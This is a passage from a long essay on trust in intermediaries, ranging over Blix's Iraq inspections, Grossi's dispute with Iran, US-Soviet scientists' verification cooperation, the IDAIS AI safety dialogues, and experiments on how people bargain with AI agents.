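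France, Germany, Russia and China took the reports as proof that inspection was working, while the United States and Britain quoted them as proof that Iraq was still breaking its obligations. Both readings had some basis, because Blix was careful not to say whether the missing weapons existed. Iraq claimed to have destroyed them in 1991 but could not show it, and Blix warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing". Anthrax was the case in which he came closest to asserting that something remained, but he went through the evidence with his scientists and decided it was not compelling.

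Governments could believe Blix completely and still disagree about whether Iraq had hidden weapons. Suppose inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding any hidden weapons, and found none. A government that was 90 per cent sure of the weapons beforehand should still be 82 per cent sure, while one that was 50 per cent sure should now be 33 per cent sure. If further months of inspection had raised the overall chance of discovery to 75 per cent, again with nothing found, the figures would have been 69 and 20 per cent, and the first government would still have thought the weapons probably existed.

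Blix said that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and American officials at the UN and the State Department never criticised his work. He said the hostile press stories came from lower levels. ElBaradei was criticised more openly. Four days before the invasion, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme.

The American government was no longer waiting for the inspectors' conclusions, so even a personal endorsement of both inspectors would not have settled the matter. Blix thought that more inspection would have led to continued containment, with some items still missing and Iraq under watch. The American government wanted something more decisive. The inspectors' supporters on the Council could not stop the war, because the United States and Britain went ahead without a further resolution and began the invasion on 20 March.

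American teams searched for the weapons for the next year and a half. A group led by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, issued the final report in the autumn of 2004. The group had found no stockpiles, only some old munitions from before 1991. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, although Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended.

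ElBaradei had therefore been right, and Blix had been right not to claim more than he knew. Butler told Scoblic in 1999 that he felt certain Iraq was making chemical and biological agents again. The searches did not support this, but he was right that Iraq was working on longer-range missiles. Ekéus was more accurate in February 2000, a month after the Council turned him down, when he said that Iraq held no large quantities of weapons and was trying to keep the ability to produce them.

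Being right did little for the inspectors' standing in Washington. The American government opposed a third term for ElBaradei in 2005 and gave way only when it found little support. Blix thought that if anyone in military circles had studied the reports UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had been publishing for years, American soldiers would not have expected to stumble on weapons everywhere. Some of those reports were by Ekéus, the candidate Washington had wanted.

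### Grossi and Iran

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has directed the IAEA since December 2019. The chronology of his dispute with Iran appears in the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-state Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council.

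A week later Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, said his country had "no trust" in Grossi unless he fundamentally changed his approach. According to A News, Kamalvandi said that Grossi behaved like a politician and that his reports and public remarks helped European governments, the United States and Israel put pressure on Iran. Kamalvandi also doubted that the agency could keep Iranian information confidential. He said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites because Iran's enemies wanted that information for further attacks.

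Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, went further, saying that Grossi had made the agency part of a chain that led from technical reports to political justification and then to war, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026). Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, which takes Iran's side, repeats an accusation that the agency gave Israel details identifying nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Grossi denies that the agency leaked such information.

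Iran also complains that Grossi is alarmed about its uranium but silent about the bombing. Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı, İran'ın kendisine yönelttiği eleştirileri "siyasi bir tepki" olarak nitelendirdi* (2026) reports that he dismissed this criticism in June as a political reaction. He did tell the Board, as the November report records, that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law and the agency's statute, but Iran wants him to condemn the United States and Israel for the bombing. He also told the Security Council in October that admitting inspectors was "Iran's legal obligation", in the words of Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

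By late November 2026 the inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Before June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency cannot conclude that none of it has been diverted to other uses. Blix's warning applies again here, and Tabnak makes the same point in introducing the report, that an inability to verify is not proof of diversion. Grossi said in June that there was no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

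### The man, the agency or the war

Kamalvandi made the best case that the problem is Grossi himself by comparing him with his predecessor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano. In Javan Online's *کمالوندی*, which carries a fuller version of the interview, he says that Iran also had extensive dealings with the agency under Amano, but that Amano did not constantly give interviews and make accusations. Iranians were less kind to Amano while he was in office. In 2011, after he reported evidence of past weapons research, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad accused him of doing America's bidding. Relations improved after the 2015 nuclear agreement, when Amano could report that Iran was complying. Kamalvandi may remember Amano as quieter partly because these later reports were more favorable to Iran.

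Iran's conduct towards Grossi also suggests that he is not the main obstacle. In September 2025, three months after the first attacks, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement with him in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. Inspectors visited Bushehr in the same month that Kamalvandi announced that Iran did not trust Grossi. When a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, set out the terms for inspectors to return to the damaged sites, he asked for a permanent end to the war and for the United States to meet Iran's demands. His terms, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), did not include a new director general.

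The complaint about leaks concerns the agency, and a more reserved director might not be able to fix it. The complaint about the use of its reports also involves member governments, which voted to find Iran in breach and to refer it to the Security Council, though they relied on what Grossi had told them. Israel began bombing a day after the vote to find Iran in breach, which gives Iran's accusation some force, but Israel must have been preparing an attack of that size for much longer.

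Iran's wartime reason for secrecy would apply to any inspector, even one it considered perfectly honest. Inspection under the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed reduced what each side stood to lose if the other cheated. For Iran, telling inspectors where its uranium is could increase what it stands to lose, because the Board that receives their reports includes the United States, which has bombed Iranian sites in two successive years. Iran must still meet its obligations, and the secrecy would be just as useful if it were hiding a weapons programme. But the danger of another attack explains the refusal better than Grossi's interviews do.

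Grossi has made the personal complaint easier to believe by running for UN secretary-general while the dispute goes on. Kydd argued that the prospect of future work can keep a mediator honest, but the permanent members of the Security Council decide who gets this job, and one of them is at war with Iran, the state Grossi inspects. Baghaei said in October that Grossi would find it hard to break his habit of not acting independently. The following month, Iran's mission in Vienna accused him of taking sides in what he condemns, as Voice of Vienna's *Iran Accuses Nuclear Watchdog Chief of Picking Sides on Condemnations* (2026) reports. Yet any permanent member, including Russia and China, can veto a candidate, so pleasing Washington alone would not get Grossi elected.

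Grossi does not yet have enough support in the Security Council to become secretary-general. A winner needs at least nine votes and no veto. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, seven of the fifteen members encouraged his candidacy and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged it, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación* (2026) adds that the other two permanent members supported him. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven votes, but two permanent members opposed her. As of 4 December, the Council had not chosen anyone to take office on 1 January. Members do not reveal how they voted, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran's complaints reduced Grossi's support.

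If he loses, he can stay in Vienna until his term ends in December 2027. His successor will report to the same Board about the same missing uranium. If Iran lets the successor's inspectors into the bombed sites while the war and Iran's demands on Washington are still unresolved, that would suggest its quarrel with Grossi was more personal than it now appears.

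## American and Soviet nuclear scientists

In July 1986, American seismologists who did not work for any government set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that often sued American federal agencies, sponsored them in partnership with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Over the next three decades, American and Soviet (later Russian) scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions, visited each other's weapons laboratories and secured plutonium together.

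### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that nobody could verify a halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, hoped to answer that argument by putting seismic stations near both countries' test sites. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls drafting identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev for permission. A young Soviet diplomat, Vitaly Churkin, insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, which Cochran thought wrecked the idea.

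Cochran made more progress through scientific contacts. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, talked to Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, who agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow. Cochran first met Velikhov there and presented his plan on 22 May 1986. Six days later, Velikhov signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind. Rapport can explain little of this first step, since the two sides barely knew each other.

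A seismic station records how the ground moves when waves from a distant explosion or earthquake pass through it. As van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, seismologists first work out a magnitude M from the size of the waves and then estimate the explosion's yield from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

Here q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that come from earlier tests. The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock under each test site. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath Kazakhstan carries them well, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from abroad than an American one of the same size. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965.

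The correction had become a political issue. In 1974 the two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both observed it, although the US Senate had not ratified it, but during the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame these accusations on a bias correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Stations in Kazakhstan could improve the correction by recording American tests, because the US government knew the yields of its own explosions and seismic waves weaken as much from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction.

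Stations inside the Soviet Union could also record several kinds of wave, while distant stations had relied on one. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, combining them reduces the factor to e^(ln K/√Z). If one method is accurate to within a factor of 2, about 95 per cent of its measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods would narrow the range to roughly 100 to 225 kilotons.

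The two governments had come close to a similar arrangement before. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, in Russia, and Moscow accepted a few months later. By then Washington had decided that the export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan prevented it from supplying the equipment. NRDC faced fewer obstacles. It did not need the consent of departments that opposed a test ban, and Moscow could admit its instruments without conceding anything in formal negotiations. Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the group raised about $1 million in three weeks. The State Department neither endorsed the project nor tried to stop it at that stage.

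Moscow also stood to gain from the visits. Velikhov used them to advertise Gorbachev's new openness, and one of the American seismologists said in the Los Angeles Times article *UC San Diego Seismologists* that he suspected the Soviets had reasons "other than just scientific".

Even so, the Soviet military did not fully trust the visitors. The team reached Moscow in July with 20 tons of equipment but no permission to go to the test site. Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, and the first station opened within days, about 200 kilometres from the site. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, an official flew to each station before every test to switch off and seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. However, NRDC received advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had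 never announced before.

American officials were no more accommodating. They limited Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country and barred them from the Nevada stations unless they first watched a demonstration of the US government's preferred measuring technique. Officials eventually relented, and Velikhov led a delegation to Nevada. By 1988 the arrangement no longer depended on Cochran and Velikhov. That year an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey began a larger joint programme with the Soviet Academy, with about 20 stations planned.

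### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States preferred a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which shows the speed of the shock wave and so indicates the yield. The cable must be placed precisely, because near 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance between the holes changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

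Reagan wanted new verification rules based on CORRTEX before he would ask the Senate to ratify the treaty. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how the two governments tried to settle the argument by measuring real explosions.

1. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. These scientists had designed weapons against each other for decades and had never worked together.
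2. That December the two governments agreed to design an experiment, and their foreign ministers signed the terms in Moscow the following May.
3. Teams from each country brought their instruments to the other's test site and prepared them alongside their hosts.
4. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet specialists in the control room. The Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September, with Americans present.
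5. The scientists could then compare measurements made beside each explosion with estimates from distant seismic stations.

The Nevada results embarrassed the hosts. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Neither government alleged a violation, and neither had reason to, because CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 kilotons could come from any yield between about 125 and 212. For the explosion at Semipalatinsk, *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two seismic estimates and obtained 113 kilotons.

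Seismic measurement, which the Reagan administration had dismissed as inadequate, therefore looked about as good as CORRTEX. The two governments still included on-site measurement in their new rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990.

Van der Vink and Paine think the exercise delayed a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because it works only if the country being monitored allows a hole next to its bomb. Paine worked at NRDC, which wanted a complete ban. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed one, also wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw the technique's limitations as virtues, because discussing the technique used up time.

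Soviet participants remembered the personal contact more than the measurements of explosive yield. Viktor Mikhailov, who led their technical team in Nevada, considered the main result to be "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, from the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, recalled that the two teams built confidence step by step. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992 and could then approve visits himself.

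### Hecker and the closed cities

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left Russia with a vast nuclear complex and little money to guard it. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had met Mikhailov during the 1988 experiment. He now proposed joint research to the US Department of Energy, arguing that Russian weapons scientists who had peaceful work would be less likely to sell their knowledge.

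Hecker recalls in CISAC's *Nuclear cooperation essential* that in February 1992 he and John Nuckolls, the director of the Livermore laboratory, visited Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk), the two Russian cities where scientists designed nuclear weapons. Neither city had appeared on Soviet maps. The Russian directors, Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, visited Los Alamos and Livermore the same month.

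The fullest account of what followed is *Doomed to Cooperate*, Hecker's two-volume edited collection of recollections by more than a hundred participants. The title comes from Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister, who said that the scientists were "doomed to work on these things together" (quoted in Toevs 2023, *Cooperation in a Closed Nuclear City*). The contributors know details that nobody else could supply, but they are also judging their own careers.

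Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* (2005) is more detached, though it too relies partly on interviews with participants. It compares two attempts to protect Russia's plutonium and enriched uranium from theft. The official programme began in 1992 with about $10 million. Committees in Washington prepared every position, and the two governments had only one substantial exchange every few months. After nearly two years they agreed to improve security on a production line at Elektrostal that held only low-enriched uranium, which posed almost no danger. The agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site.

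The laboratories, meanwhile, had started with basic physics. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed a contract in October 1992 for experiments with very strong magnetic fields, which they carried out the next year. In April 1994 Charles Curtis, the new under-secretary of energy, told Hecker to extend the work to nuclear security and promised to find the money. Scientists at Arzamas-16 got Moscow's approval by telephone over a weekend. Within six weeks Hecker had signed six contracts there, and construction of a model security system began within two months.

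Progress slowed in the late 1990s. By 2005 the two countries had spent more than a billion dollars and adequately secured less than half of the material. Talmadge blames officials in both capitals, who took control from the scientists as the budget grew. She doesn't attribute the slowdown to harder sites being left for last, because the scientists had started with some of the most sensitive. She also thinks worsening relations don't fully explain it, because joint work on the Russian navy's nuclear fuel continued to go well.

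Her explanation is persuasive, but the people involved had also changed. Hecker stepped down as director of Los Alamos in 1997, and *Nuclear Materials*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits much of the early progress to the years of close partnership between the laboratories and Curtis. Tighter control and the loss of well-placed sponsors may each have slowed the work. Scientists who resented the new rules would also have been inclined to tell Talmadge that the rules were to blame.

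### Plutonium at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union conducted more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk and left behind enough plutonium for a dozen or more weapons, some of it in tunnels under Degelen Mountain. Kazakhstan inherited the site but did not know exactly what was there.

Hecker visited the site in April 1998. *The Human Dimension to Kazakhstan's Plutonium Mountain* (Hecker, 2023) describes kilometre-long trenches that thieves had dug with industrial machinery, apparently in search of copper cable. Hecker feared they would find plutonium as well. According to the Pulitzer Center, Russian experts who had worked at the site were unwilling to return until they saw photographs of the scavenging.

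At a meeting in Almaty in June 1999, the Russians disclosed that there was also plutonium in boreholes at Balapan, another part of the site. The three countries divided the work. Russian scientists knew which experiments had left plutonium and where, Americans who had done similar tests could judge how easily a thief might use it, and Kazakh engineers sealed it off. The United States paid for the operation at Degelen Mountain, which cost about $150 million. The Belfer Center notes that the scientists had to overcome deep suspicion within their own governments. Bureaucratic delays stopped work for a time around the attacks of September 2001, while the scavengers carried on. The three presidents did not announce the project until 2012.

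### Friendship, professional standards and money

Many participants describe the cooperation as a story of friendship. One scientist told Talmadge that the first contacts were "like meeting old colleagues". Friendship probably made the telephone calls of 1994 easier, and Hecker's personal connections got him a hearing in Russia about Semipalatinsk. But the Russians went back to the site because of what his photographs showed. The cooperation also did not require lasting friendships. Cochran told an interviewer in 2026 that he had not stayed in touch with Velikhov after their projects ended.

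A shared professional standard explains more of the trust between American and Soviet nuclear scientists than personal rapport does. In the late 1980s someone in the Soviet Academy told Velikhov he had an instrument that could detect a nuclear warhead from a mile away. A joint group of American and Soviet physicists wrote a paper showing this was impossible. Velikhov then agreed to let Americans test radiation detectors beside a real warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, which they did in July 1989.

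Velikhov had also taken Cochran and three members of Congress to a disputed radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1987. The Pentagon said it was built to direct missile defences in battle. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long for that purpose. Cochran still agreed with the Pentagon that the radar's location violated a treaty. Because the scientists were willing to contradict either government if their measurements showed it was wrong, both sides had a reason to believe them when they agreed with a government's claim.

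Weapons designers could also recognise in one another experience that outsiders lacked. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, a Russian engineer remarked that nuclear weapons "stink when taken apart", according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. Any participants who had dismantled one would have known from their own work that this was true.

Technical skill did not show that a scientist was being candid, however. An American physicist could check a Russian's calculation but could not tell whether the Russian's ministry had declared all its plutonium. At Semipalatinsk, the Americans could examine the places the Russians named but could not easily discover any they left out. The Russians therefore gave better evidence of good faith by telling the Americans about Balapan than by showing technical skill.

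American money mattered most in the security work. Mikhailov toured Congress in October 1991 asking for help, apparently to build a secure store for warheads, and neither Russia nor Kazakhstan could have paid for the work at Semipalatinsk. But money cannot explain how the relationship began, because the Soviet Academy provided buildings, boreholes and power lines for the seismic stations in 1986, and Soviet weapons scientists suggested more joint experiments as early as 1988, before their country collapsed. In the early 1990s, the official programme also had more money for nuclear security than the laboratories but achieved less.

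### What ended in 2014

Hecker (2016) recounts in *Epilogue* that after the crisis over Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists and kept them from attending each other's conferences. Cooperation had already declined over the previous decade because the two sides wanted different things. Washington was still willing to work on nuclear security but withheld approval for joint science and nuclear energy projects, while Moscow wanted those projects but no longer wanted American help with security in its own nuclear complex.

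Russia's preferences fit the idea that it had accepted the security work out of need and lost interest as the need passed. Russia still wanted the science, which fits less well with the idea that it had only ever wanted money. Either way, the scientists' trust in each other was not enough to get them permission to travel. A column reposted by SOFREP reported that in October 2016 Vladimir Putin also suspended an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium.

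Hecker lists what remained in 2016, including the security improvements, unused government agreements that could support new projects, and a "reservoir of good will". He also notes that nobody had stolen a Russian nuclear weapon, though Russian guards deserve some of the credit. In 2018, on the thirtieth anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists in Snezhinsk sent congratulations to their American colleagues. By then, most of the people who had worked together in 1988 were retired or near the end of their careers, and their successors had had few chances to meet.

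### Dialogues among AI scientists

Chinese and Western computer scientists have held their own unofficial meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin in China, Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Stuart Russell in the United States started them. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Gardels compares them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* to the 1950s conferences where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons.

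The main public results are joint statements. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference, reports that the Shanghai meeting called for "red lines" that AI systems must not cross and for research into systems that are safe by design. The London declaration concerns the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems.

The meetings may also have strengthened their Chinese participants at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI Safety and Development Association, in which Yao is a prominent figure, partly to scientists' growing involvement in international discussions. It also cites domestic priorities and years of manoeuvring by influential advisers.

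Official talks have moved more slowly. In May 2024 the American side brought technical experts, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted to discuss export controls. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Trust could then grow out of the work and would not be needed to start it.

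The seismologists of 1986 began in much the same way, but they could detect Soviet tests without Moscow's permission. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a station in Norway could record it. AI researchers have no comparable way to measure from abroad what a company is training inside its data centre.

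## Experiments on how people bargain with AI

Some companies already let AI systems bargain for them. According to Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Walmart began using one in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Like an envoy, such a system represents someone else, and the people it bargains with have to decide how far to rely on it. Researchers have studied that decision mainly by having volunteers play simple games for small sums of money.

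These experiments separately measure what people offer an AI counterpart, what they expect of it, and whether they accept it as a mediator. Discussions of "trust in AI" often mix these up, although the answers can differ. Someone who expects an AI to cooperate may offer it less for that reason, since a cooperative partner is easy to exploit. Someone who lets an AI help him prepare for talks may still not want it carrying messages between him and an enemy.

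### The cost of an AI label

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had groups of three people divide 12 points. Any two players could close a deal by choosing the same division and holding it for ten seconds, and the third could join them. Anyone outside the deal got nothing. The points lost value continuously and were worthless after two minutes. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received a bonus of at most £3.06, based on one round chosen at random.

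Players could not talk to each other. They saw each opponent labelled as Human or AI but did not see their own label. All 2,234 players in the analysis were people recruited online in the United States, including those labelled AI. Any consistent difference between players labelled Human and those labelled AI therefore came from the label rather than from how an AI bargains. About 9 per cent said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were real AI systems.

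In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by players shown as human. Players shown as AI were part of the final deal less often (83.5 per cent of rounds, against 88.2 per cent) and received less when they were included (£0.873 on average, against £0.996).

Worse terms account for roughly 71 per cent of the gap, and exclusion for the rest. The difference in terms (£0.123) multiplied by the average rate of inclusion (0.859) is about £0.106, and the difference in inclusion (0.047) multiplied by the average payoff (£0.935) is about £0.044. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out.

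Players shown as AI also earned about £0.12 less in deals that all three accepted, so a rule guaranteeing an AI's principal a place in the agreement would not have removed the disadvantage.

Godazgar and colleagues had registered five predictions before they collected the data.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Players shown as AI earn less | Supported |
| Players with one opponent of each kind make more deals with the human | Partly supported: 62.9 per cent of two-player deals for players shown as human, but 52.8 per cent for players shown as AI, which is compatible with no preference |
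| First offers to AI opponents are lower | Supported, by about 0.73 points |
| Players keep more for themselves when their partner is an AI | Not supported: 5.37 points against 5.26 in two-player deals |
| The disadvantage is smaller when the AI acts for a person | Not supported: a gap of £0.148 against £0.160 |

The prediction about what players keep failed narrowly. Under the one-sided test the researchers had planned, the difference in points would have been significant (p = 0.044), but the difference in money would not (p = 0.076).

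The result on delegation is the most relevant to diplomacy. Half the groups read that some players might be AI agents, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. In the second case, a low offer to the AI would cost a person money. The gap hardly changed, but the estimate is imprecise. A further test could not quite rule out an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.051), so delegation may help a little.

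The gap also did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds. The players labeled as AI were actually people, but behaving like people was not enough to overcome the effect of the label.

### Bargaining against a real AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used an actual AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They recruited 78 people, mostly students, at the University of Osaka and divided them equally between three conditions.

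In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points.

1. The first player proposes a division. If the second accepts, both receive their shares in full.
2. If the second player refuses, he makes a counter-offer. A deal at this stage is worth less to both, because the first player receives only 60 per cent of his agreed share and the second only 40 per cent.
3. If the first player refuses that, he makes a last offer, and a deal now pays only 36 and 16 per cent of the agreed shares. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

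Working backwards gives the result for two players who care only about money. At the last stage the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to him. The second player must offer him 60 points at the middle stage, since 60 per cent of 60 is 36. That leaves the second player 40 points, worth 16. So the first player can open by offering 16, which the second has no reason to refuse.

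Almost nobody in the experiment offered so little. The table shows human players' average opening offers and how often they accepted opening offers below 50.

| Opponent | Average opening offer | Acceptance of offers below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| An AI whose earnings went to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| An AI whose earnings might go to another participant | 38.3 | 97.6% |

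People offered less to the AI than to each other. They proposed an even split 27 times to a person but only 9 times to the AI whose earnings went to nobody. They were no more likely to refuse a low offer from that AI than from a person. The AI's opening offer was exactly 40 in 253 of 260 cases, so participants in the two AI conditions responded to nearly identical offers.

Before play began, participants' predictions of opening offers did not differ significantly between the human condition and the condition with an AI that earned money for nobody. People in the AI condition still offered less, so different predictions about opening offers are a poor explanation for their lower generosity.

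Participants also reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the AI. In the last five rounds, they were more likely to refuse a low offer from a person than one from the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants had come to see a person's low offer as deliberately unfair. People might therefore tolerate demands from an AI negotiator that would insult them if a human made them, at least until they consider who instructed the AI.

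### When a person stands behind the AI

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether having a human beneficiary helps an AI. In Osaka, the possibility that another participant would receive the AI's earnings raised acceptance of its low offers by more than 11 percentage points. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, telling players that an AI might be acting for someone made almost no difference.

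The findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. A beneficiary did not raise the average offer in Osaka either. Refusing an offer is harder to excuse than making a low one, because a refusal may destroy money that another person would have received, while a low offer only claims a larger share for the proposer, as people do in most bargaining. Godazgar and colleagues measured how players divided the points and whom they included. Their players could always try a different division or partner, so they rarely had to choose between accepting an AI's offer and leaving its principal with nothing.

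Fu and colleagues add that the first player in their game already had a strong position, and that concern for an unknown beneficiary may have been too weak to make him give up the advantage. Their payment rule also casts some doubt on the increase in acceptance. In the beneficiary condition, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of receiving what an AI had earned against someone else, instead of his own earnings. Participants read that their pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but not explicitly that the AI they faced might be earning for another person. Most reported understanding the rule, but anyone who thought he might receive his own opponent's earnings had a selfish reason to accept nearly everything.

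A much larger experiment supports the finding on offers. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five standard games in pairs. (A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own.) ChatGPT could decide for one member of each pair, either because that player chose to use it or at random, and the player kept whatever it earned. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers offered about 6 per cent less when ChatGPT, rather than the other player, would respond.

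Their finding on acceptance is harder to reconcile with the one from Osaka, because people demanded slightly more, not less, when ChatGPT made the offer on someone's behalf. The comparisons differ, since Dvorak and colleagues compared an AI acting for a person with that person acting for themselves, while the main Osaka comparison was with an AI acting for nobody. But the Osaka participants also accepted low offers more often from an AI with a beneficiary than from each other. The results may differ because Dvorak and colleagues asked people for the lowest offer they would take, while the Osaka participants had an actual offer in front of them and could see how much they would lose by refusing.

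Dvorak and colleagues also tried to make the AI represent participants more faithfully. Participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they cared more about fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as someone with those preferences would. Their partners knew this but treated the AI no better than they did without this personalisation.

In most of the diplomatic cases, the representative improved the principal's position. Moscow gave more weight to an American promise because Robert Kennedy delivered it, and GAM accepted 14,700 Indonesian soldiers in Aceh on Ahtisaari's word. In these games, however, ordinary people with no history of bad faith did worse because an AI represented them.

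### Rational, cooperative or neither

In the trust game, one player decides whether to send money, which increases before it arrives, and the other decides how much to send back. Dvorak and colleagues found that 74 per cent of players trusted a person with their money, but 62 per cent did so when ChatGPT would decide on the person's behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, cooperation fell from 56 to 49 per cent when ChatGPT would decide. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the AI's trustworthiness and cooperativeness at 2.08 and people's at 2.25.

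Players were too pessimistic. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, a PsyPost news report on the experiment, Petrova (2026) notes that ChatGPT mostly made cooperative and generous choices. Players lost money because of their caution in every game except one, which involved guessing the same answer as a partner.

Dvorak and colleagues also tested what happens when players aren't told whether an AI is deciding. These players treated their partners much as they treated people, although they expected many of them to be using ChatGPT. Suspecting that an AI might be involved did much less harm than being told that one was. When they had the choice, participants did delegate about 40 per cent of their decisions to the AI.

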